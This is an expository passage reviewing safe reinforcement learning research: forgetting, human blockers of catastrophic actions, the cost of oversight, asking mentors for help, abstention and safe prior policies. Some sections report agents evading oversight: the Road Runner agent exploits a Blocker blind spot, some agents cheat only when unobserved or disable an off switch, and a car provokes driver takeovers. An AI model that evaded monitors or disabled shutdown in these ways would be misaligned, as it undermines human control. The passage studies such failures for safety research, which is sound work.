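These experiments used the networks of 2016 and 2017, some of them with a single layer of 128 hidden units, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. But researchers still design systems to avoid the same problem. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a simulated four-legged robot with a network that predicts whether it will stay on its feet over the next few steps. They keep safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draw a fixed share from each, because otherwise the network could forget earlier failures as the robot improves. Their prediction horizon resembles the fear radius. A horizon of half a second worked best, while a full second tended to make the robot too cautious and its predictions less reliable on new terrain.

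Ju and colleagues did not test their robot without the separate buffers. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a test of a different algorithm, which rehearses earlier situations while it explores new ones. Without the rehearsal buffer, training became unstable and the agent lost the ability to stay safe in more of the situations it had already learned to handle.

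A change of task can also bring old violations back. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot arm a sequence of jobs: turning off a tap, pushing a button and closing a drawer. In every job, the arm had to avoid tipping a coffee mug that stood in the way. One of their agents used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm designed to keep harm below a limit. Its violations jumped when the job changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. They jumped again when the button job came round a second time. The new movements may explain part of the first jump, but the second suggests that the agent had forgotten some of what it had learned. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) had already found that CPO forgets more than an ordinary algorithm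 with protection against forgetting.

Coursey and colleagues combined that kind of protection with a penalty in a method called Safe EWC. It subtracts five times the harm from the reward and resists changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. Safe EWC avoided the jumps in violations but completed only 14% of its tasks, while CPO completed 85%. Some of this safety probably came from doing less, because an arm that seldom reaches the button has fewer chances to knock over the mug.

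Coursey and colleagues also tried removing the penalty and protecting weights less strongly where the old policy had caused harm, so that unsafe habits were free to change. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, this version scored 6,294 for total violations, close to the 6,423 with ordinary protection. Safe EWC scored 393, so the agent still needed the penalty to give up the unsafe behaviour. All these experiments limit harm only on average, and they leave open how an agent could keep learning under a rule it must never break.

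Forgetting also affects language-model agents. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a coding agent that practised on a changing set of programming tasks. Between training steps 350 and 500, its average reward on tasks it no longer practised fell by about ten points, from roughly 0.95 to 0.85 on one set. The share of tasks it solved in all four attempts fell from about 87% to 70%. Part of the loss came from badly formatted or unfinished answers. These were ordinary skills, so the result doesn't show that such an agent would forget a penalty for a dangerous command. But the score used to track training covered only the tasks still in use, so it didn't show the loss. It also wouldn't have shown a rise in the probability of a dangerous command that had dropped out of the practice tasks.

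## Human blocking of catastrophic actions

An agent can receive the penalty for a catastrophe without causing one if somebody stops the action in time. A driving instructor can use a second brake pedal to show a learner that they should have stopped at a junction, before they hit anyone. Saunders and colleagues based their 2017 scheme on this idea and tested it on three Atari games.

### How the scheme works

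Suppose a person supervises the delivery robot. At each step, the person sees the robot's state and the action it proposes before it moves. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, such as turning along the landing, and the robot receives a penalty instead of its usual reward. Otherwise, the robot carries out the action. A computer records every state and proposed action, and whether the person blocked it.

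These labels train a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. Once the Blocker does well on labelled examples it wasn't trained on, it takes over from the person. It stays in place permanently because the agent may still attempt a catastrophe through random exploration or forgetting.

To the robot, a blocked attempt looks much like a fall. In an earlier version of the scheme, which Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a blocked agent simply stays where it is and receives the penalty. At the top step, where turning is worth 0.607, one blocked attempt changes the robot's entry for driving forward from 0 to

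0.1 × (−50 + 0.99 × 0.607) ≈ −4.94.

A real fall would have changed it to −5. The robot has learned almost exactly the same thing and is still on the landing.

The AI still needs an example to learn from, but the penalty is now for an attempt that a person blocked rather than for a catastrophe that happened. A robot stopped at the top of the stairs can learn to avoid them without falling, because the person who stopped it already knew the danger.

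The person's estimates of how good each action is don't have to be precise. Abel and colleagues consider someone whose estimates are wrong by at most β for any action. If this person blocks every action that seems more than 2β worse than the best one, the action that is actually best always gets through, and no action that gets through is more than 4β worse than it. For the robot, falling is about 50 worse than turning, so estimates accurate to within 10 would be enough to block every fall. But the estimates have to be that accurate in every state the robot can reach.

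### Results in three games

Saunders and colleagues had a person watch every frame of a slowed-down game for the first 4.5 hours of training. The Blocker, a small image-recognition network, then took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. It scored each proposed action and blocked any that scored above a threshold. A missed catastrophe was much worse than a false alarm, so the threshold could start very low and rise only until the agent was able to learn the game.

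The agent caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, where it had to avoid shooting its own defensive barriers, and it still learned to play both games well. Agents trained with only a penalty never stopped causing catastrophes. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with. One had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, and the Blocker still stopped every attempt.

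Road Runner was harder. A coyote chases the player, and losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. The scheme cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. But at the lower rate, ten million frames would still contain about 1,000 deaths.

An early version of the Blocker did much worse, because the game rewards dying at the right moment. A player who does so repeats part of the first level, where the agent can earn more points than on the unfamiliar second level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the coyote there. The Blocker presumably didn't recognise the danger because that position looks unlike the others. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

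Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and then retrained it. This cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, but they made the corrections only after the agent had died many times.

The agent got past the Blocker by trial and error, which required no information about the Blocker's existence. While exploring, it tried many ways of dying. The Blocker penalised those it detected but missed one that earned reward in the game, so training made that one more common. Reinforcement learning in effect searches for the Blocker's mistakes whenever a catastrophe earns reward. Good results on held-out examples can't rule out such mistakes, because the examples come from an earlier and less skilled agent. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back to label more examples as the agent's behaviour changes. That would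 help only if the person returned before the agent found a mistake.

### Why a safer agent costs more to oversee

The person has to keep watching until the Blocker has seen enough attempted catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time this takes as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time the person needs for each observation, N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per attempt. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Multiplying them gives about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

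The figure was this low because the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe so often. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the person had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples to teach the Blocker one very simple rule would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour shifts.

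So each blocked catastrophe takes more human time as the agent gets safer, because the person spends nearly all of that time approving harmless actions. The agent still needs oversight, since at one attempt per 100,000 frames it would cause about 100 catastrophes in ten million frames if nobody blocked them. The problem is worse for a language-model agent that issues a destructive command once in a million tasks. A reviewer would have to check about 120 million tasks to collect 120 examples.

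Dangers that appear late in training also lengthen the time a person must spend watching the agent. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a player can die by walking off ledges in many different rooms, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that an agent of the time might need 100 million frames to reach them all. Watching that many frames would take a person at least a year.

Training the Blocker on a clumsy agent, which attempts catastrophes often, and then using it on a capable one could save labour. This worked in Pong, where every catastrophe looks much the same. But a Blocker trained this way could miss catastrophes that emerge later, such as the fatal corner in Road Runner, which became a problem only after the agent had trained for 16 million frames. Saunders and colleagues also propose agents that deliberately look for catastrophes early on, while a person is there to block them. This would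 lower ρ, but preventing each catastrophe would then depend on the person's attention.

### Dangers that a person cannot block

The person must also be able to recognise the danger. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that an overseer could spot without being good at the game. Someone reviewing a coding agent's commands may have a harder job, because a script that deletes the only backup can look like routine maintenance.

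Blocking works only if the person sees the danger while it can still be avoided. Once the delivery robot is in an irrecoverable state, blocking its next action cannot prevent the catastrophe, so the person would have to intervene while the robot is still speeding up in the corridor. Abel and colleagues note that someone overseeing a fast car would likewise have to recognise the danger some time before the crash.

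Finally, events must be slow enough for the person to react. Saunders and colleagues put the minimum time for a human judgement at 0.1 seconds, which excludes tasks that are fast by nature. A computer task can be paused for review, but pausing at every command may make the agent learn too slowly for the method to be practical.

### Avoiding the act or relying on the block

An agent that never causes a catastrophe while a Blocker is watching might still cause one once the Blocker is gone. Whether it does depends partly on how it was penalised for blocked attempts. If the person stops the delivery robot at the top step but gives it no penalty, the robot stays where it is and can turn on its next move. Its estimate for driving forward therefore rises towards 0.99 × 0.607, or about 0.60, which is nearly as high as its estimate for turning. The robot has learned that driving off the edge delays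 it by one step, which is true only as long as somebody stops it.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of dependence in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Run time assurance is an automatic filter that uses a model of the system, instead of human judgement, to replace unsafe actions. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft, then tested each agent with the filter on and with it off. The table gives average success rates for one learning algorithm with one type of filter.

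| Task | Penalty when the filter intervened | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, the average return of agents trained without a penalty for interventions fell from about 2 to −22 when the filter was turned off. Only the penalties for exceeding the speed limit are large enough to explain such a drop, so these agents had probably been relying on the filter to slow them down. Penalizing interventions reduced this dependence but did not remove it. The penalty was only 0.001 per step, compared with a reward of 1 for docking, and Hamilton and colleagues did not test larger ones.

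Whether an agent became dependent on the filter also varied with the random numbers used in training. Agents that trained without a filter and took penalties for real violations were consistently among the best when tested without one. They could learn this way because a simulated spacecraft can break the speed limit thousands of times without doing any harm. When training itself must be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend combining a filter with a penalty for each intervention.

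The effect of a block on learning also depends on which action the learning algorithm records. In the schemes of Saunders and Abel, the agent learns about the action it proposed, so the block becomes part of its environment. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what happens if the algorithm records the action that was actually carried out. In that case, when the robot proposes driving forward and the Blocker makes it turn, Q-learning updates the entry for turning and leaves the entry for driving forward unchanged.

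Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning then learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. This gives the agent no reason to rely on the Blocker or to evade it. However, the proof assumes that the agent carries out every action in every state again and again. A perfect Blocker would always stop the robot from driving off the edge, so the robot would never learn the value of that action.

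Other algorithms do take interventions into account, and this can make them evade oversight. Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small world where an agent could do a task either in simulation or for real. In both versions, it could do the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward for one extra point. Before the real version, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in the simulation. If the agent exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points.

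Q-learning agents chose the real task, tried to exploit a flaw in its reward and were caught. Agents trained with a variant of Sarsa, which learns from the actions carried out, chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward. Agents trained this way behaved honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Each method gave the same result in all 100 runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agents are preferable even though they received less reward, because the overseer can see from their behaviour that the reward has a flaw.

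Ignoring interventions also has a drawback. In a second test, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. In a third, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Agents trained with Q-learning left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with evolution strategies or the Sarsa variant avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can avoid both failures by choosing which changes the algorithm treats as part of the world, but must know about each kind of change in advance.

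### Learning from a driver who takes over

An agent whose action is blocked learns only that the action was wrong, but if a person takes the controls, the agent also sees what to do instead. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) uses this extra information to train a car in a driving simulator, with a person at a steering wheel ready to take over. The method, HACO, needs no reward for driving well. At each takeover, it raises the value estimate for the person's action and lowers the estimate for the car's.

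Training took about 50 minutes, and the human driver was in control for just over a quarter of the steps. The car had about 30 collisions during training. The best ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which received a penalty for each collision, had about 2,770 and needed more than 30 times as many steps. Human oversight prevented nearly all collisions, though 30 would still be far too many on a real road.

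Although the driver made the training safe, the finished policy was no safer than the penalised agent's. On new roads without a driver, the HACO car reached its destination in 83% of drives and had about 0.8 collisions per drive. The penalised agent reached its destination in 82% of drives and had about 0.7 collisions per drive, compared with 0.16 for a human expert.

HACO also penalizes the car for each takeover, and Li and colleagues found that it failed without this penalty. The car could then rely on takeovers, and it drove straight at the edge of the road, which made the person take over and supply the highly valued actions. Tested alone, it never reached its destination. A fixed penalty for every takeover didn't work either, because the car could avoid takeovers by doing nothing, and it stayed at the starting point. The version that worked gives a larger penalty the further the car's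 action is from the driver's. People often take over a moment late, when the car may already be correcting its mistake, and the penalty is then small. Each variant was trained only once, so the evidence is thin, but both failures are easy to explain.

Later driving systems use similar signals. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a real unmanned ground vehicle by assigning a value of +1 to the driver's action and −1 to the action the driver overrode. The usual updates spread these values to steps without a takeover. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still penalises both takeovers and safety violations, in simulation.

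### Robot arms and production cars

People supervising robot arms mostly step in because the robot is stuck, not because it is about to do damage. *Q-OIL* (2026) had eight people supervise simulated robots and found that they tended to intervene when progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) adds that the timing of interventions strongly affects learning, and that letting a robot explore within safety limits often works better than frequent guidance. Interventions are therefore noisy labels, and a classifier trained on them would copy the mistakes.

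Many interventions are routine, so software can take over most of them. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect when a robot arm has stopped making progress and steer it back to a promising position. On five real tasks, such as inserting a tube and folding a towel, this cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, while the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%.

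In tests of its successor, reported in *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a person controlled only 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54% for a method that relies on human corrections. Human or automated help still covered 56% of training steps, but nearly all of it was automated. People took over mainly early in training, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states. After training, the arm succeeded in 89.67% of attempts.

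Lin and colleagues also try to prevent the policy from becoming dependent on automated help. Their system periodically withdraws that help for a period, which it lengthens if the policy performs well enough and shortens after a safety failure. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, and its success rate in tests rose from zero to 88%. They did not measure how much the unassisted periods contributed to these increases.

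The 0.77% figure covers only the steps a person controlled and leaves out the time spent watching. A person still had to be ready to override the robot, and the labour formula of Saunders and colleagues counts that time. Automating the routine corrections makes oversight less tiring, but it doesn't show that people can safely stop watching the robot.

Car makers can collect interventions on a much larger scale, because their customers already sit behind the wheel. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from production cars in three Chinese cities. Drivers sometimes took over when the car's plan was fine, and sometimes only after the car should already have reacted. Training the car to copy these late takeovers would teach it to react late too.

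To correct for this, Ren and colleagues shifted the drivers' manoeuvres earlier in half-second steps and added variations of the car's own plans. A second model, trained on normal driving and on the takeovers, scored these candidates. The car then learned from the best candidate instead of the recorded manoeuvre, but only for the six seconds before a takeover and only if the candidate scored clearly higher. In reconstructions of real traffic scenes, this raised the success rate from 70.87% to 81.60%, while copying the recordings raised it to 75.30%. The improved model still failed in nearly one scene in five, so these cars continue to need an attentive driver.

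## Asking for help and declining to act

A person who blocks catastrophic actions has to watch every step, though most are harmless. An agent could save much of this labour by acting alone in familiar situations and asking for help in unfamiliar ones. Research on such agents consists mostly of proofs, which start from why ordinary learning algorithms fail when some errors are permanent.

### Why an agent that tries everything ends in a trap

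Theorists judge a learning algorithm by its *regret*, the reward the best policy would have collected minus what the agent collected. The usual goal is *sublinear* regret, which means the total may keep growing but the average per step shrinks towards zero. An agent that makes 100 serious mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million is on course to meet this goal.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two tiny worlds to show why no algorithm can be guaranteed to do well in every world when mistakes are permanent. In one world, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the agent earns 0 forever. In the other, the effects of a and b are swapped. The agent can't tell the worlds apart until it acts, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them. A state that permanently ruins the agent's prospects is called a *trap*.

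Most proofs avoid the problem by assuming there are no traps or that someone resets the agent after each run. Others measure regret only from the agent's current position, so an agent already in a trap incurs no regret for having entered it. Kosoy points out that algorithms with this last kind of guarantee eventually enter every trap they encounter if they work in enough different worlds.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a similar result for almost any world a computer could simulate. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every such world, it eventually does as well as is still possible from its current situation. This is a weak requirement, since an agent stuck in a trap can meet it. Even so, they prove that such an agent will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself.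 They argue that, for an agent in the real world, losing that ability would mean losing most of its other abilities too.

Suppose a robot has tried a risky manoeuvre 50 times, gained nothing and given it up for good. Its experience is also consistent with a world where the 51st attempt brings the maximum reward for ever. A robot that gives up would do badly in that world, so an agent that must do well in every world can never give up. If the manoeuvre has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004%. The proof assumes that the real world doesn't offer near-maximal reward for ever, but the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time behave this way even without that assumption.

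An agent can stop exploring if it accepts that it may never find the best policy. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always earns 0.5, and a second action might start to earn 1 at some unknown time. An agent that calculates the odds tries the second action early on. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever earn 1 is about 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, which is less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent stops. But with other beliefs about the odds, it would have carried on.

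### Survival as a product of probabilities

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the usual reward with a probability of survival. At each step t, the agent sees an input x_t and chooses an action y_t. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability that the action avoids a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is therefore the product

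μ_1(x_1, y_1) × μ_2(x_2, y_2) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T).

The agent can also ask a mentor, who shows it what to do with the current input. Its regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus its own. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it can learn without a catastrophe or a penalty.

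Sublinear regret can still leave catastrophe almost certain. Suppose the risk at each step of a T-step run is 1/√T. The risk per step falls from 1% in a run of 10,000 steps to 0.1% in a run of a million, but the chance of surviving the whole run falls from about e^−100 to about e^−1000. Even a risk of 1/T per step leaves only about a 37% chance of survival. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* regret to approach zero as T grows, which is possible because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful in a longer run. They also require the number of queries to grow more slowly than T, so that the agent asks about a shrinking share of its inputs.

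To act alone, the agent must be able to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Using the mentor's answer for a similar input adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

### An example with two drugs

Suppose a program has to give one of two drugs to each of a million patients, based on a blood measurement between 0 and 1. The wrong drug can be fatal. The mentor is a doctor who always chooses correctly. L is 1, and the program may ask the doctor about 1,000 of the patients.

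Plaut and colleagues prove that this can be hopeless. For example, the line from 0 to 1 could be divided into 10,000 equal bands, with a coin toss deciding which drug is right in each. Both drugs are harmless at the edges of a band, but the risk from the wrong one rises to 1/20,000 in the middle, which is the steepest rise that local generalisation allows. The doctor's answer in one band gives no information about which drug is right in the next.

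After 1,000 questions, the program knows the right drug in at most 1,000 bands and must guess for about 900,000 patients. About 450,000 of them get the wrong drug, with an average risk of 1/40,000 each. The chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 77,000, even though the doctor would have saved everyone. Knowing all the measurements in advance wouldn't help. In longer runs, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of patients, some choice of bands makes a catastrophe almost certain.

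The program can do much better if the doctor follows a simple rule, such as drug A below some threshold and drug B above it. Each answer then rules out many possible thresholds. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of rules that includes the mentor's, and that this class has a finite *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every possible combination of answers. For thresholds it is 1, because with two patients, no threshold gives B to the one with the lower measurement and A to the one with the higher. For the 10,000 bands it is 10,000. The inputs also must not be too concentrated in one place. If an adversary can choose them freely, the theorem requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

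Under these assumptions, the algorithm's total regret and its rate of queries both approach zero. The algorithm gives each candidate rule a weight. At random moments it asks the mentor, here a doctor, and lowers the weights of the rules that got the answer wrong. For each patient, it picks a rule according to the weights and checks whether the doctor has already given the drug that rule recommends to someone with a similar measurement. If not, it asks the doctor.

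For example, suppose the doctor's threshold is 0.62, and the doctor has given A to a patient at 0.55 and B to one at 0.70. The program's current rule puts the threshold at 0.65, and it asks the doctor whenever the nearest matching case is more than 0.05 away. For a patient at 0.58, it proposes A and goes ahead, because the doctor gave A at 0.55. For a patient at 0.64, it wrongly proposes A, but it asks because the nearest A is 0.09 away. If the doctor had already given A to someone at 0.61, the program would have gone ahead and made the mistake, adding a risk of no more than 0.03.

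The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk from each one. With a million patients, the theorem uses a much stricter distance of 0.0001. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the program makes about 100 mistakes with a risk of at most 0.0001 each, for a total risk of 1%, and asks for help with roughly 100,000 patients. With a billion patients, the total risk falls to 0.1%, and the share of patients it needs help with falls from 10% to about 3%.

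### Actions that change what comes next

This model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. This works for a fixed list of patients, but it can hide the damage when an action affects later inputs. For example, a robot that has fallen down the stairs may do as well from there as any mentor could, even though a mentor would never have fallen.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same starting point. Under this comparison, an agent that enters a trap at the first step loses reward relative to the mentor at every later step.

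They prove that the earlier approach still works. If an algorithm's total added risk in the catastrophe model is at most R, its regret in the new model is at most (T + 1) × R. Roughly, the proof treats any departure from the mentor's likely path as the catastrophe. A departure can lose at most 1 unit of reward at each remaining step, so if its probability is at most R, the expected loss is at most about T × R. Because R approaches zero as T grows, the average loss per step does too.

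The agent can therefore get nearly as much reward as its mentor in a world with traps, infinitely many states and no resets, while asking for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier guarantee of this kind.

The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If n numbers describe each state, the number of queries grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, again ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 queries when n is 1 and more than 530,000 when n is 10. Halving the share of steps with a query when n is 10 would take a run about four million times as long. Starting the agent with recorded examples could reduce the number of queries considerably, but the 2025 proof doesn't cover this.

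### Delegation and pessimism

Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the mentor behaves. The mentor must never enter a trap and must choose the best action with at least some small probability, but may otherwise perform poorly.

At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and plans the best policy for it. It takes an action itself only if the mentor might also take that action under every hypothesis still on its list. Otherwise it delegates the choice to the mentor. In the two tiny worlds, it delegates first and sees the mentor choose action a. That rules out the world where a leads to the trap, so the agent can safely continue alone. Because the agent drops very unlikely hypotheses, there is a small risk that it drops the true one and makes an error.

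Kosoy's limit on the number of delegations grows only tenfold if the agent plans over a period 10,000 times as long. But the limit also grows roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, and the proof requires a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues objected in 2025 that an agent in the real world never sees exactly the same state twice.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of world models. Their agent takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches β, say 95%, and judges each policy by how it would do in the worst of them. If every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent defers to its mentor. It also tends to defer when the mentor seems likely to do much better. In the long run, it earns at least as much as the mentor, and its probability of deferring approaches zero.

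A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause an event that has never happened before, because one of its models matches the real world exactly until the event happens and then gives zero reward for ever. No observation can count against this model until the event occurs. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always takes the model into account, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. This acts like a penalty for a catastrophe that nobody has listed or experienced.

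This protection holds with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w), where β is the share of the agent's beliefs that its models must cover, w is the initial probability of the true model, and c is the probability of the zero-reward model relative to that of the true model. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires models that cover 99.99999% of the agent's beliefs. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which makes the true model more probable. Even then, the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models. The proof also applies to harmless new events, so the agent may leave many useful first attempts to the mentor.

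In a small experiment, Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee, an agent that is more likely to ask a mentor for help when it expects to learn a lot from the answer. The agent moved around a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. On average, it earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. However, the theory guarantees only that Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor. Mentee could still enter a trap while acting on its own mistaken belief.

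### Abstaining without a mentor

There may not be enough people to supervise every AI system, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. For each input, the agent either *commits*, following a policy it already has, or *abstains*. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that committing pays off at one familiar input, and the reward can change by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

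They prove that caution is necessary. If inputs can be so extreme that their average distance from the familiar point is infinite, an agent that always commits on the first input can have infinite expected regret. But caution isn't always enough. Suppose every input is at distance T. An agent that commits once could lose LT − 1, while one that always abstains could miss a reward of 1 at each of T steps. The agent has no safe way to find out which is the case, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

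Their algorithm always abstains on inputs beyond a distance of about ln T, which is 13.8 for a million steps. It divides the region within that distance into small cells and commits in each one until the results show that committing does harm, then abstains there permanently. If the inputs are independent and come from a fixed distribution, the average regret approaches zero.

This agent still learns about harm by causing it, as an agent with a penalty does. The fixed distance limits each loss to about 14L in a run of a million steps, but that helps only if a loss that large is tolerable. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model a long enough run can make up for any single loss, but it can't make up for a patient's death. To rule out a catastrophe, the designers would have to know L and choose a distance that keeps every possible loss below the catastrophic level.

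### Where the assumptions can fail

All guarantees that involve a mentor depend on the mentor's competence. Plaut and colleagues (2024) write that without a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the system at all. But a mentor has an easier job than someone who blocks an agent's actions. Cohen and Hutter note that a person might never carry out a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions, but might fail to recognise it when an agent proposes it.

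An agent can also trust the wrong adviser. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit locations in a simulated world in the right order and learned to do so by following a partner. When it was paired with a new partner that visited them in the worst possible order, the agent kept following and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. It could see its own rewards, so it had enough information to notice the problem. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues don't use rewards, so they would also copy a bad mentor.

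These algorithms also need a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar situations, which is an open problem. The 2025 paper gives the example of two X-rays, one with a 3 mm spot and one with a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, the agent would have to treat the two images as very different for local generalisation to hold. The same is true of two commands that differ only in the name of the database they delete.

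Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a trained agent could tell when it needed help. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so an agent can learn to run to the end instead of looking for the coin. Asking for help consistently improved performance when conditions changed. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Its internal state apparently didn't represent the coin, so the agent didn't recognize a coin in a new place as unfamiliar. This evidence comes from one game and one training method, but the same cause could easily arise elsewhere, because ordinary training gives an agent little reason to represent things that haven't affected its reward.

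Finally, the agent needs a safe way to wait. Mentors in these models answer before anything else happens, and abstaining in Liaw and Plaut's model never does harm. A coding agent can usually pause before it deletes a database and lose only time. But a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. The delivery robot also has to ask before it reaches an irrecoverable state. Where stopping is dangerous, the designers have to give the agent another action that they already know is safe.

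## Starting from a policy that is already safe

An agent that has a known safe action for every situation it will meet already has a safe policy. Researchers call this a *safe prior policy*. It may be slow, such as a rule that usually sends the delivery robot round by the back corridor, and the agent's task is to improve on it while staying safe. The robot can learn this way without falling, because whoever supplied the policy already knew how to avoid falls.

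### Testing a new policy on old records

The most cautious way to improve is to keep running the prior policy and study its records. Suppose the robot has taken the back corridor on 80% of trips through one junction and the landing on 20%. An engineer wants to know, without running it, how well a policy that takes the landing on 80% of trips would do.

*Importance sampling* gives an estimate by reweighting the old trips. The new policy is four times as likely to cross the landing, so each of those trips counts four times, and each corridor trip counts a quarter. With the landing worth 0.67 and the corridor 0.55, the weighted average is

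0.2 × 4 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.55 ≈ 0.65,

which is what the new policy would earn.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned this estimate into a safety test. Their algorithm uses a fifth of the records to choose a new policy and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on its expected return. If the bound reaches a level the user has set, such as the old policy's return, the algorithm proposes the new policy. Otherwise it reports no solution, and the old policy stays in use. Separate test data matter because an algorithm that tried many policies on the same records would probably find one that passed by luck.

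They tried it on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The strictest version of the bound needed 900 recorded runs to improve the policy, while a version that relies on resampling the data needed as few as 50. The algorithm wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, below the permitted 5%.

Longer tasks are harder because the weights multiply. If a run contains ten decisions like the one at the junction, its weight can exceed a million, and a few runs then dominate the estimate. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) notes that a tight bound of this kind can take ten million runs. In an experiment in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), policies that differed too much from the old one could not be approved using importance sampling.

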